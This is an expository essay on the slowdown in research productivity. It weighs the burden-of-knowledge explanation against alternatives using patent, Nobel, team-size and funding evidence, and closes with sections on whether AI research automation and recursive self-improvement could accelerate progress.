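The patent data cover only a quarter of a century, too short a period to show whether training has lengthened over the long run, so Jones also looked at Nobel Prize winners in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics. Among 544 winners whose prizewinning work dates from 1873 to 1998, the age at which they did that work rose by 5.8 years per century, and the age at which they received their highest degree rose by 4.1 years. On average, they received that degree at 26.5 and did their prizewinning work at 38.6.

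The later degrees suggest that longer preparation, rather than an ageing profession alone, accounts for much of the delay. But the date explains less than 3 percent of the variation in the age of achievement, so many recent winners still did their best work young. Ordinary doctoral students also finished later in all major fields between 1967 and 1986, and Jones cites a National Research Council report that attributes this to students taking more years to complete their doctoral programmes.

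Jones argues that training has lengthened because there is more to learn, and his evidence is that expertise narrowed at the same time. If the knowledge needed to reach the edge of a field had not grown, people who studied for longer should have ended up with broader expertise. Longer programmes alone would not show that there is more to learn, since universities may keep students longer because they are cheap labour or because there are few jobs for them to go to.

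### What larger teams produce

Teams have grown in almost every kind of research. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) summarises a 2007 study by Jones and two co-authors, which covered 19.9 million papers. Team size increased in 170 of 171 fields of science and engineering, in all 54 fields of social science, and in 24 of 27 fields in the arts and humanities. The average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years, while more than 90 percent of arts and humanities papers still had a single author.

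Some of this growth has causes other than the burden of knowledge. Physicists must share particle accelerators, email has made it easier to work with distant colleagues, and laboratories now list as authors people they would once have thanked in a footnote. Scientists under pressure to publish may also join more projects to spread their risk. But mathematicians have little equipment to share, and the proportion of their papers written by teams still rose from 19 to 57 percent.

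Papers by teams also attract more citations. In science and engineering, a two-author paper received 1.30 times as many citations as a solo paper in the 1950s, and 1.74 times as many in the 1990s. Divided equally between the two authors, that is 0.65 of a solo paper's citations each in the 1950s and 0.87 in the 1990s. By this measure, people in pairs still produced less per person than people working alone, but the gap had narrowed, as it would if researchers were finding it harder to cover a whole project alone. The measure is crude because a joint paper may take each author more or less than half the time of a solo paper.

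Teams also overtook solo scientists in producing the most influential papers. In the 1950s, a scientist working alone was more likely than a team to write one of the most cited papers. By about 2000, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations.

Citation counts don't distinguish between opening a new line of work and extending an old one. In a 2019 study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software products, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans found that large teams tended to develop existing ideas, while small teams more often disrupted them. Their disruption score is closely related to the one that Park, Leahey and Funk used, so missing references in the databases could distort it as well. If the finding is right, the move to larger teams has changed the kind of work that research produces as well as the number of people it takes.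 But breaking up large teams might not yield more disruptive work, since people may form small teams when they have an unusual idea and large ones when the task is already clear.

Jones's model assumes that partners find each other at once and spend no time coordinating, so it makes specialisation look more productive than it is. A pair has one working relationship to maintain, a team of four has six, and a team of eight has 28. If both partners in the made-up career spent a tenth of their time explaining things to each other, their lifetime output would fall from 17 projects each to about 15.

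Specialists also have to find partners whose skills fit theirs. In later work that Agrawal and colleagues describe, Jones argues that this can keep skills scarce in poor countries. Where few people have the complementary skills, deep training pays badly, so few people get it. Funders may also struggle to judge research. If no single scientist knows enough to carry out a project, a single reviewer may not know enough to assess it, so Jones suggests using teams of reviewers.

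### Soviet mathematics after 1990

Knowledge, computers, travel and academic careers all changed during the same decades, so trends alone can't show which of them made teams grow. Agrawal and colleagues therefore studied the collapse of the Soviet Union, when knowledge increased suddenly in some fields and much less in others.

Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but their government restricted their travel, publishing abroad and access to foreign journals. Few Western mathematicians read Russian, and only some Soviet journals were translated, so much of the work remained unknown abroad. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had asked everyone in America who might help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. In 1990 a Soviet colleague told him that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

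The Soviets were much stronger in some subfields than in others. Agrawal and colleagues compared the three subfields where the Soviets had published most relative to Americans (integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations) with the three where the Soviets had published least, which included commutative algebra. They used papers from 1970 to 2010 and left out every paper with a Soviet author, so that new collaborations with Soviets could not affect the result.

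| Average authors per paper | Before 1990 | After 1990 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subfields where Soviets were strong | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33 percent |
| Subfields where Soviets were weak | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23 percent |

The second row shows roughly what would have happened anyway, because of email and other changes that affected all mathematicians. After allowing for lasting differences between subfields and for yearly changes common to all of them, Agrawal and colleagues estimate that teams grew 8 percent more in subfields where the Soviets had been strong. The gap between the two groups was stable from 1971 to 1990 and then began to widen, but the change took about eight years to become statistically significant. That delay is consistent with a slow response through the training of new mathematicians, but other causes could also have contributed during that time.

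Two further results support the explanation. In a sample of 1,012 papers, mathematicians in the Soviet-strong subfields increased their citations of Soviet journals more than the others did. They also specialised more, as the number of topics an author had published on in the previous five years fell by 7 percent relative to the comparison group. When Agrawal and colleagues followed the same people over time, the fall was only about 1 percent, so most of it came from differences between authors. Among mathematicians five years into their publishing careers, it was 6 percent. Both figures fit Jones's account, in which people choose their breadth during training and most of the adjustment comes from new generations.

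Soviet mathematicians also emigrated after 1990 and competed for jobs in America and Europe, which could have pushed others into teams for safety. Agrawal and colleagues repeated the test on Japanese journals, since Japan received no notable influx of Soviet mathematicians, and found an extra increase of about 7 percent. The published version of the study, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016), adds that the effect was unrelated to the number of Soviet scholars living nearby. Competition for jobs is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although mathematicians do move between countries and the authors don't rule it out.

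The main comparison involves only six subfields, so something peculiar to one of them could considerably affect the result. The extra growth is 4 to 5 percent and still statistically significant when Agrawal and colleagues compare the top three, five or ten subfields with all the rest, but it is no longer distinguishable from zero when they use the full ranking of 33 subfields.

This is the best causal evidence for the burden of knowledge, but it covers only one part of the mechanism, which is how a sudden supply of existing knowledge changed the way mathematicians outside the Soviet Union organised their work. Agrawal and colleagues point out that people may absorb a gradual increase more easily. They also didn't measure whether each mathematician became less productive, which is the part that matters for growth. Soviet results also gave Western mathematicians new methods, and the mathematicians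 may have formed teams to use these rather than to cope with having more to learn.

Agrawal and colleagues roughly calculate that the new knowledge accounts for 24 percent of the growth of teams in the Soviet-strong subfields (8 percent out of 33). They decline to call this a lower bound because it depends on many other assumptions. The share could well be smaller in fields such as experimental physics, where expensive equipment is another reason to work together.

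### Whether better theories lighten the burden

Scientists don't have to learn everything their predecessors knew. Astronomers in the tradition of Ptolemy described the motions of the planets with a complicated system of epicycles, small circles whose centres move along larger circles, which students had to master. Newton derived these motions from a few laws of motion and gravitation, so astronomers could explain more while learning less about epicycles. If most great discoveries compress knowledge like this, the training needed to reach the edge of a field might not get longer.

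People can also use knowledge they have never learned. A biologist can use an electron microscope without knowing how to build one, and a programmer can write useful software without studying how chips work. This is also specialisation, but people trade the results instead of joining a team, and it can make each of them more productive.

Jones allows for compression in his model. In the 2005 version he leaves the sign of δ open, and he mentions Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which a new framework replaces an old one, as a reason why it might be negative. He also names a future revolution of this kind as one way to escape the burden. Better teaching is another, though he expects human physiology to limit how fast people can learn. (A machine that did the learning for them would not face the same limit.)

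He replies that inventors still started later, changed fields less and worked in larger teams, as he had predicted, even though scientists simplified theories and bought better instruments throughout the period he studied. His figures therefore already include the benefit of those improvements. A theory that makes old questions easy also often raises new ones. Once astronomers had Newton's laws, they could try to predict the return of comets and the small pulls of the planets on each other, which took a lot more mathematics.

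The reply is fairly convincing about the recent past if Jones's measures reflect what people need to know. It is weaker if universities and funders reward narrow work for other reasons, since the same trends would appear without a growing burden. It also doesn't rule out a large simplification in the future.

### How much of the slowdown this explains

Nobody has established what share of the fall in research productivity comes from the burden of knowledge. That would require an estimate of β, the effect of breadth on an innovator's output. Jones shows that innovators' expertise has narrowed, but he doesn't estimate how much this reduces their output. If β is close to zero, the same trends in training and teams would hardly affect growth.

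Growth figures can't be used to tell the burden of knowledge from the fishing out of ideas, because both have the same effect in Jones's growth equation. He says either could reduce the size or number of innovations. He suggests that economists may treat the burden as the underlying reason for what looks like fishing out, or as a further drag on top of it.

Jones says the growth of teams is roughly large enough to explain a 50 percent fall in patents per American research worker since 1975. But if inventors appear on patents as often as before, a 35 percent increase in team size over 24 years reduces patents per inventor by only about a quarter. At the average rate that Bloom and colleagues estimate for the whole economy, research productivity would have fallen by 72 percent over the same period, which is equivalent to more than four successive falls of a quarter.

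Even that comparison could overstate or understate the burden's share. Some of the growth in teams has other causes, as the Soviet case suggests, which would make the share smaller. The share would be larger if narrow specialists also have less valuable ideas, because a count of patents doesn't measure their value.

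## Other explanations of the slowdown

The slowdown has four main explanations besides the burden of knowledge. People may have made the easiest discoveries first. Funders and universities may reward safe work. Regulation and cost may keep inventions out of use. Or companies may still find good ideas, but such ideas add less to economic growth than they once did. Several of these could be true at once, but they call for different remedies.

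### The easiest discoveries came first

This explanation is the fishing-out effect from the idea production function. Unlike the burden of knowledge, it would slow researchers even if they were as well trained for their field as their predecessors were.

Some of the evidence compares discoveries directly instead of using economic output. An extract in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018) describes how Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields. Physicists gave the highest ratings to the 1910s to 1930s, when quantum mechanics took shape, and broadly lower ratings to later decades. Chemists and life scientists rated the second half of the century above the first, but their ratings showed no clear trend within the second half. Matt Clancy points out in *Science is getting harder*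 that the number of scientists rose substantially between 1950 and 1980. The best discoveries should therefore have improved, because they came from a larger pool.

Scientists may overrate old discoveries because later work has had more time to build on them. Counting research topics avoids that problem. Staša Milojević, whose work Clancy describes, drew samples of 10,000 topics from the titles of papers and counted how many were different. The number rose for most of the twentieth century, but the rise slowed after the 1970s and eventually stopped. Scientists may be running out of new questions, or they may be concentrating on the same ones to help their careers.

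The main objection is that new fields keep opening. In 1894, shortly before quantum theory and relativity, the physicist Albert Michelson said that physicists had already found the more important fundamental laws. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) also object, in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, that if research at companies were becoming 8 to 10 percent less productive every year, managers should have noticed and cut spending on it, but they have spent more. Market growth partly explains this. A 1 percent improvement is worth ten times as much to a company with ten times the sales, so the company can afford to pay more for it.

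### Funders and careers reward safe work

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and told him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and it later won him a share of a Nobel Prize.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* to introduce a comparison of two funders. NIH grants typically last three to five years, pay for a specified project and are hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, funds a scientist for five years, usually renews the appointment at least once, and lets the scientist change direction. According to MIT News, the study followed 73 Hughes scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995, and one of its comparison groups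 was 393 NIH-funded winners of early-career prizes.

The Hughes scientists published 39 percent more papers than similar prize winners, and 96 percent more papers that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations. They also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Having more failures as well as more successes suggests that they took bigger risks, and not only that Hughes picked better people. But Hughes didn't choose its scientists at random, and extra money or prestige could explain part of the difference.

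Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 NIH grant periods between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including how disruptive a grant's papers were and how far the scientist had moved from earlier work. On every measure, NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants 4 to 11 percentage points less often than the safest tenth. The average renewal rate was 45 percent. The risky grants it did renew generally led to papers cited by more patents, so NIH probably penalizes risk too heavily.

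Reviewers don't seem to dislike new topics as such, because NIH renewed grants for novel work more often. But *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises two studies from other countries with different results. In one, a Swiss funding programme gave lower ratings to scientists who do novel work. In the other, from Japan, competitive grants produced more novel work than block funding on average, but less among low-status scientists.

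Career incentives may also favour safe work. According to an essay in UnHerd (2023), scientists who enter a new area have few colleagues there to cite their results, so universities that reward citations push people towards crowded topics.

Collison and Nielsen end *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* by calling for "a large-scale institutional response". Their survey doesn't show that institutions caused the problem, however, and Azoulay and Greenblatt provide some evidence against that explanation, since they found that the penalty for risk stayed about the same size over the period. A constant penalty makes science less productive than it could be, but doesn't by itself make productivity fall. It could contribute to a fall if this kind of funding came to cover more of science, or if scientists increasingly left their risky ideas out of their applications.

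### Regulation and cost keep inventions out of use

An invention raises measured productivity only when people use it. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* imagines that seed companies keep breeding better varieties but farmers don't buy them, because they haven't heard of them or think switching is risky. Crop yields would stagnate even though the research was going well. Legal barriers can have the same effect, as critics of nuclear regulation argue.

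In medicine, regulation and past success can combine to slow progress. When the patent on a successful drug expires, doctors can prescribe a cheap version, and anyone selling a new drug must show regulators and insurers that it is worth adding to the old one. Researchers quoted in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* call this the "better than the Beatles" problem, and consider it intractable and likely to get worse. Looser rules would only partly help, because patients would still have the old drug.

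The timing of the slowdown fits regulation as a general cause, since the United States created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, about when productivity growth fell. But it also fits the oil shocks of the 1970s. According to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok found that federal regulation alone can't explain why American businesses start up and expand less than they used to. This doesn't rule out state and local rules, such as those on building. Some regulation has benefits that output statistics leave out, such as cleaner air, so lower measured productivity isn't always a loss.

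### Ideas still arrive but growth does not follow

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) most directly challenges the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. The researchers linked American patents to census records of private employers from 1977 to 2021, which let them study how much research it takes to produce a patent separately from how much growth follows from one.

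Fort and colleagues found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. A 10 percent increase in a company's research spending was associated with about 2.5 percent more patents in the late 1970s and nearly 5 percent more by 2012–16. Earlier studies had found that patents per researcher were falling. Fort and colleagues also found that patents per dollar fell among publicly listed companies, but those companies account for a shrinking share of patents.

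The second step, from patents to sales per worker, hasn't weakened either. In 1977–82, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at companies whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. In 2012–17, the difference was 3.7 points. These correlations don't prove that the patents caused the growth.

The decline appears in the remainder. The table adds up their five-year estimates for sales growth of all patenting companies, in percentage points (rounding affects some sums).

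| Period | Total sales growth | Predicted from patents | Predicted from employment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1987 | 7 | 5 | 10 | −7 |
| 1987–1997 | 38 | 3 | 11 | 25 |
| 1997–2007 | 25 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| 2007–2017 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

Part of the jump in 1987–1997 comes from adding financial companies to the data. Even so, the contribution of patents held up after 2007, while other influences common to all companies turned negative. So it isn't quite right that each company gets less growth from its own ideas. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may be gaining less from each other's ideas, but they don't test this.

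Weaker competition is another possible explanation. Average productivity rises when more productive companies take customers and workers from less productive ones. Suppose one company makes 100 units per worker and another makes 200, and each employs half the workers. If the more productive company expands to 70 percent of the workers, the average rises from 150 to 170 without any new idea. A study by Ryan Decker and colleagues, which Asterisk describes, found that individual American companies' productivity kept growing at its old rate, but that the less productive ones gained market share. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attribute most of the loss of business dynamism to lagging companies no longer catching up with leaders, though nobody has established why they stopped.

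Ando and colleagues explain the slowdown differently. They estimate that the return on an extra dollar of research in American manufacturing has doubled since the 1970s, but that rivals now make innovations obsolete sooner, so the gains don't last as long. For example, VisiCalc, a personal-computer spreadsheet introduced in 1979, soon had more than 18 competitors and lost its lead after Lotus released a better program in 1983.

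All of this depends on the number of patents being a reasonable measure of the number of new ideas. Companies keep many inventions secret, and a patent today may represent a smaller advance than one in 1977. Fort and colleagues partly address these problems by counting breakthrough patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Breakthroughs per research dollar rose sharply during the personal-computer and internet boom, then fell, but ended above their starting level.

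Even if patents measure ideas well, the result contradicts Bloom and colleagues less than the title suggests, since both can be right if φ lies between zero and one. The patent figures are evidence against a φ below zero, such as the estimate of −2 for the whole American economy.

### How the predictions differ

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause at work.

| Explanation | Age at first invention | Team size | Differences between fields | Effect of more research money |
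|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of knowledge | Rises | Rises | Teams largest where knowledge is deepest, ages similar | More ideas, but only after long training |
| Easy discoveries came first | No change | No change | Old fields slow, new ones surge | More ideas at a rising price |
| Safe work rewarded | Rises if funders favour long records | Rises if scientists share risks | Slowest where cautious funders dominate | Mostly more safe work |
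| Regulation and cost | No change | No change | Slowest where rules are strictest | More inventions, many unused |
| Weak commercialisation | No change | No change | Slowest where leaders face little competition | More patents, little extra growth |

Several well-known findings fit more than one explanation. The decline in disruptive papers could come from longer training, exhausted fields or cautious reviewers. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of that literature, finds many proposed mechanisms but no definitive one. Inventors are older when they get their first patent and work in larger teams, which fits both the burden of knowledge and cautious funding. The Soviet mathematics study favours the burden of knowledge, because the supply of knowledge changed suddenly there rather than the way funders chose projects.

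Computer chips are more informative. The research effort behind them grew at least eightfold, although companies pay for much of it themselves and don't need a regulator's permission to fit more transistors on a chip. Fishing out and the burden of knowledge both explain this growth well, but academic peer review and regulation do not. The surge in breakthrough patents during the computer boom also fits fishing out, if each new field brings its own supply of easy discoveries.

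Taken at face value, however, the patent figures are evidence against every explanation in which research itself yields fewer ideas, which leaves regulation and weak commercialisation as possible causes. Most likely, individual fields do get harder, new fields partly make up for this, and since the early 2000s something other than research has also held growth back. Cautious funding does seem to slow progress, but there is little evidence that its effect has grown enough to explain the decline.

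The effect of extra money also depends on what it buys. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimate from American patent applications that researchers and research equipment are poor substitutes for each other, and they attribute the slowdown to a shortage of equipment rather than of ideas. If they are right, spending on laboratories and computers would do more than hiring researchers to share the existing ones.

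Some of these causes are easier to reverse than others. Funders can offer longer grants and tolerate more failures, and governments can repeal rules or make it easier for new companies to compete. If weak competition or regulation is the main obstacle, many ideas already go unused, so a cut in research would slow growth less than the idea production function implies. No policy can bring back easy discoveries already made, though basic research may open fields with new ones. Governments cannot remove the burden of knowledge either. It will ease only if people find better ways to learn what others know, or to use it without learning it.

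## Whether AI lifts the burden of knowledge

The burden of knowledge exists because every person has to learn a field from the beginning. This applies much less to AI models, because a developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as it has chips for, each with everything the original learned. A new generation of models has to be trained again, but that takes months rather than decades.

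Copying also lowers the cost of broad expertise. In Jones's model, innovators stop broadening their expertise when further study would cost more than it would earn them over one career. A developer can spread the cost of training over thousands of copies, so it can afford to train one model on algebra, chemistry and patent law together. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) treats invention as combining ideas from different fields. A model with that range could try combinations that a specialist would have to find a partner to try.

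Copies of an AI model can also work in large teams, without first having to learn each other's vocabulary. But they tend to have the same ideas and overlook the same mistakes. This duplication lowers λ in the idea production function, so a thousand copies are probably worth less than a thousand equally able people with different backgrounds.

Lifting the burden would not by itself cause an explosion of progress. In the numerical example based on Jones's equations, narrowing expertise cut productivity growth from 2 percent a year to 1.33 percent. If AI kept expertise from narrowing, growth would only return to 2 percent. Much faster growth would require AI to increase the number of researchers or their ability.

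### Experiments, data and human checking

A model can learn only from what people have recorded, but scientists teach each other a lot of laboratory skill at the bench without writing it down. Experiments also take time, and a biologist's cells grow no faster when an AI system designs the study.

AI research has similar limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses shortages of human labour, data and several kinds of compute. It cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If AI systems propose ten times as many experiments, the company must find more chips or drop most of the proposals.

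People also have to check the work. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, most of it written by its Claude models. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up. If checking takes a tenth of the time in a project and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project goes ten times faster, and better AI can't speed it up further unless it also speeds up the checking. Passing an automatic test isn't always enough. According to a March 2026 entry in *Notes*, a series from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the test-passing code written by then-recent AI agents.

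### Results in mathematics and computer science

If AI can get around researchers' need for long training in any field, it should be able to in mathematics, because mathematicians need no laboratory and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language.

Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that in October 2026 an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT with no human input. 3-SAT is a logic problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions with three variables in each. The algorithm refuted the assumption that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, on which computer scientists had built many results.

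The work behind a number theory result from December is closer to that of the teams in Jones's model. A group of AI agents proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns the statistics of objects called class groups. One mathematician, Carlo Pagano, guided them, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), and a computer checked the main theorems.

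These results show that a system can reach the frontier of a field and extend it without having had a human career. They are weaker evidence that breadth of knowledge helped, because a system could also find a proof through speed and persistence.

AI's results have been more mixed in research that requires experiments. Anthropic had Claude agents work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

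Famous results are also a poor guide to the overall rate of discovery. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) instead uses public records to check whether the pace has changed. By August, people were finding software vulnerabilities much faster than before and mathematical results somewhat faster, but progress on optimization problems had not sped up dramatically. The mathematics estimate predates the autumn's results, so it is probably too low.

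### Narrower topics and larger teams

Most scientists use AI as a tool rather than as a colleague, and the evidence suggests that this use narrows research rather than broadening it. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but research that used AI covered a range of topics nearly 5 percent narrower. One likely reason is that the tools work best where there are already plenty of data, which draws people to the same well-studied questions. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) similarly suggests that AI may make it easier to search near existing knowledge and harder to search far from it.

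*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that AI could in principle let small teams do work that once took large ones. This had not happened by June 2026 in the preprints Brand examined in *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026). Output per author had risen since late 2022, but mostly because papers had more coauthors, and the papers didn't contain more theorems, figures or tables. Abstracts in AI research had also become more alike.

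This doesn't contradict the results in mathematics. Much of the research covered by the larger study used older tools that do one job, such as classifying images, and people still chose the questions. Scientists who have to publish many papers may use a faster tool to write more of the kind they already write.

### Recursive self-improvement

AI's effect on research matters most when the research is on AI itself. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems building better AI systems, though some people use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development and others only for a fully autonomous process (METR, 2026). *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who treats it as a spectrum. At the mild end, models write code for filtering training data, as they have for years. At the other end, which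 Amodei calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without human intervention or understanding. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

Cunningham and colleagues show that a machine able to design better machines would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion. If each improvement raises the difficulty of finding the next one more than it helps the search, progress slows even with no humans involved. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that such a machine would unquestionably set off an explosion.

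### The condition for acceleration

The idea production function makes this exact. Let A now stand for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. Suppose that when efficiency doubles, the same chips can also run twice as many equally capable AI researchers. Research effort S then grows in step with A, so we can replace S with k · A, where k is a constant:

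dA/dt = δ · (k · A)^λ · A^φ = δ · k^λ · A^(λ+φ)

growth rate of A = δ · k^λ · A^(λ+φ−1)

If λ + φ is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates without further outside input. If the sum is less than 1, the growth rate falls as A rises.

If λ = 0.7, which allows for a fair amount of duplication, and φ = 0.2, then λ + φ is 0.9 and each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 7 percent. If φ is 0.5 instead, the sum is 1.2 and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 15 percent. The table sets the initial growth rate to 100.

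| Research effort | φ | At the start | Efficiency 10 times higher | Efficiency 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of researchers | 0.5 | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| AI researchers, in step with A | 0.2 | 100 | 79 | 63 |
| AI researchers, in step with A | 0.5 | 100 | 158 | 251 |
| AI researchers, fixed compute for experiments | 0.5 | 100 | 71 | 50 |

If efficiency triples in the first year or so, growth in the φ = 0.2 case has slowed after five years to roughly one doubling a year. In the φ = 0.5 case, efficiency reaches infinity after about four and a half years, which means the equation no longer describes anything. The starting speed also matters. An economy growing by 2 percent a year with the same exponents would be growing by only 2.5 percent a year after half a century.

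The last row shows the effect of a fixed supply of compute. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, but those researchers also need chips for their experiments. Suppose S is the square root of the product of AI labour and experimental compute, so that it depends equally on both. If experimental compute can't grow, S rises only with the square root of A. The sum that has to exceed 1 is then 0.35 + 0.5, or 0.85, so progress no longer accelerates. If each AI researcher needs a fixed amount of compute to be of any use, S stops growing and progress slows as in the first row.

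One of the main questions is therefore how well AI labour can substitute for experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using ten years of data from four AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The supply of compute also isn't fixed, since the world's AI chip capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year and better AI earns money that buys more chips.

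*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that companies that share improvements can also pass the threshold together, so that progress across the industry feeds on itself even if no single company's does.

### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 6,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 of the same chips in a year. Cunningham and colleagues collect other estimates, which range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole development process. By any of these estimates, algorithms matter a great deal, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that they have dominated recent gains in capability.

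The range is wide partly because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually infer it from the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain, much as economists infer total factor productivity. Evidence also suggests that new algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. If so, some of the measured gain depends on companies continuing to build larger models and would shrink if compute stopped growing.

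The choice of estimate has large consequences. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives a return to research of 1, or λ + φ = 1 in the notation used here, which is exactly on the boundary.

They then ask whether research effort grows in step with efficiency. Between February 2025 and spring 2026, Claude models gained 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Even if staff became four times as productive over that period, as the staff themselves reported, each point added only about 9 percent to research effort, while self-sustaining acceleration would have required 15 percent. The loop was therefore a little over half as strong as needed, though Cunningham and colleagues think it has been strengthening.

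Putting the sixfold estimate into the same calculation lowers the threshold from 15 percent to a little over 9, almost exactly the observed return. But staff probably overstated their gains, and research effort may lately have grown faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again, so the calculation can't show whether the return on AI research is above or below it.

### Measured speed-ups of AI research

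Early reports of speed-ups came mostly from the people using the tools, who are not good judges of their own speed. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. The models have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

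The amount of code researchers produce is only weak evidence of how productive they are. Kwa (2026) calculates that if Anthropic's researchers produce eight times as much code, and the code is as good as before, they are more than twice as productive. Other researchers at METR disagree.

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which the company shared internal data and let staff be interviewed. Its main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on the company's own index, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, according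 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but regards that share as very uncertain.

Staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right and progress only doubled, something other than their working time, such as compute for experiments, must be holding it back. METR considers the survey very weak evidence, so exaggeration could also explain most of the gap between the two figures.

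METR points out further weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. To avoid helping other developers go faster, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

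A new technique can also speed up progress for a while before its gains run out, and this can look like feedback from AI doing research. The research group Epoch AI found in April 2026 that three of four measures of capability had accelerated, and that the timing matched the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. That acceleration may have owed little to such feedback.

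### Forecasts of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reacted strongly to METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

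They reach these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated histories in which AI has already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

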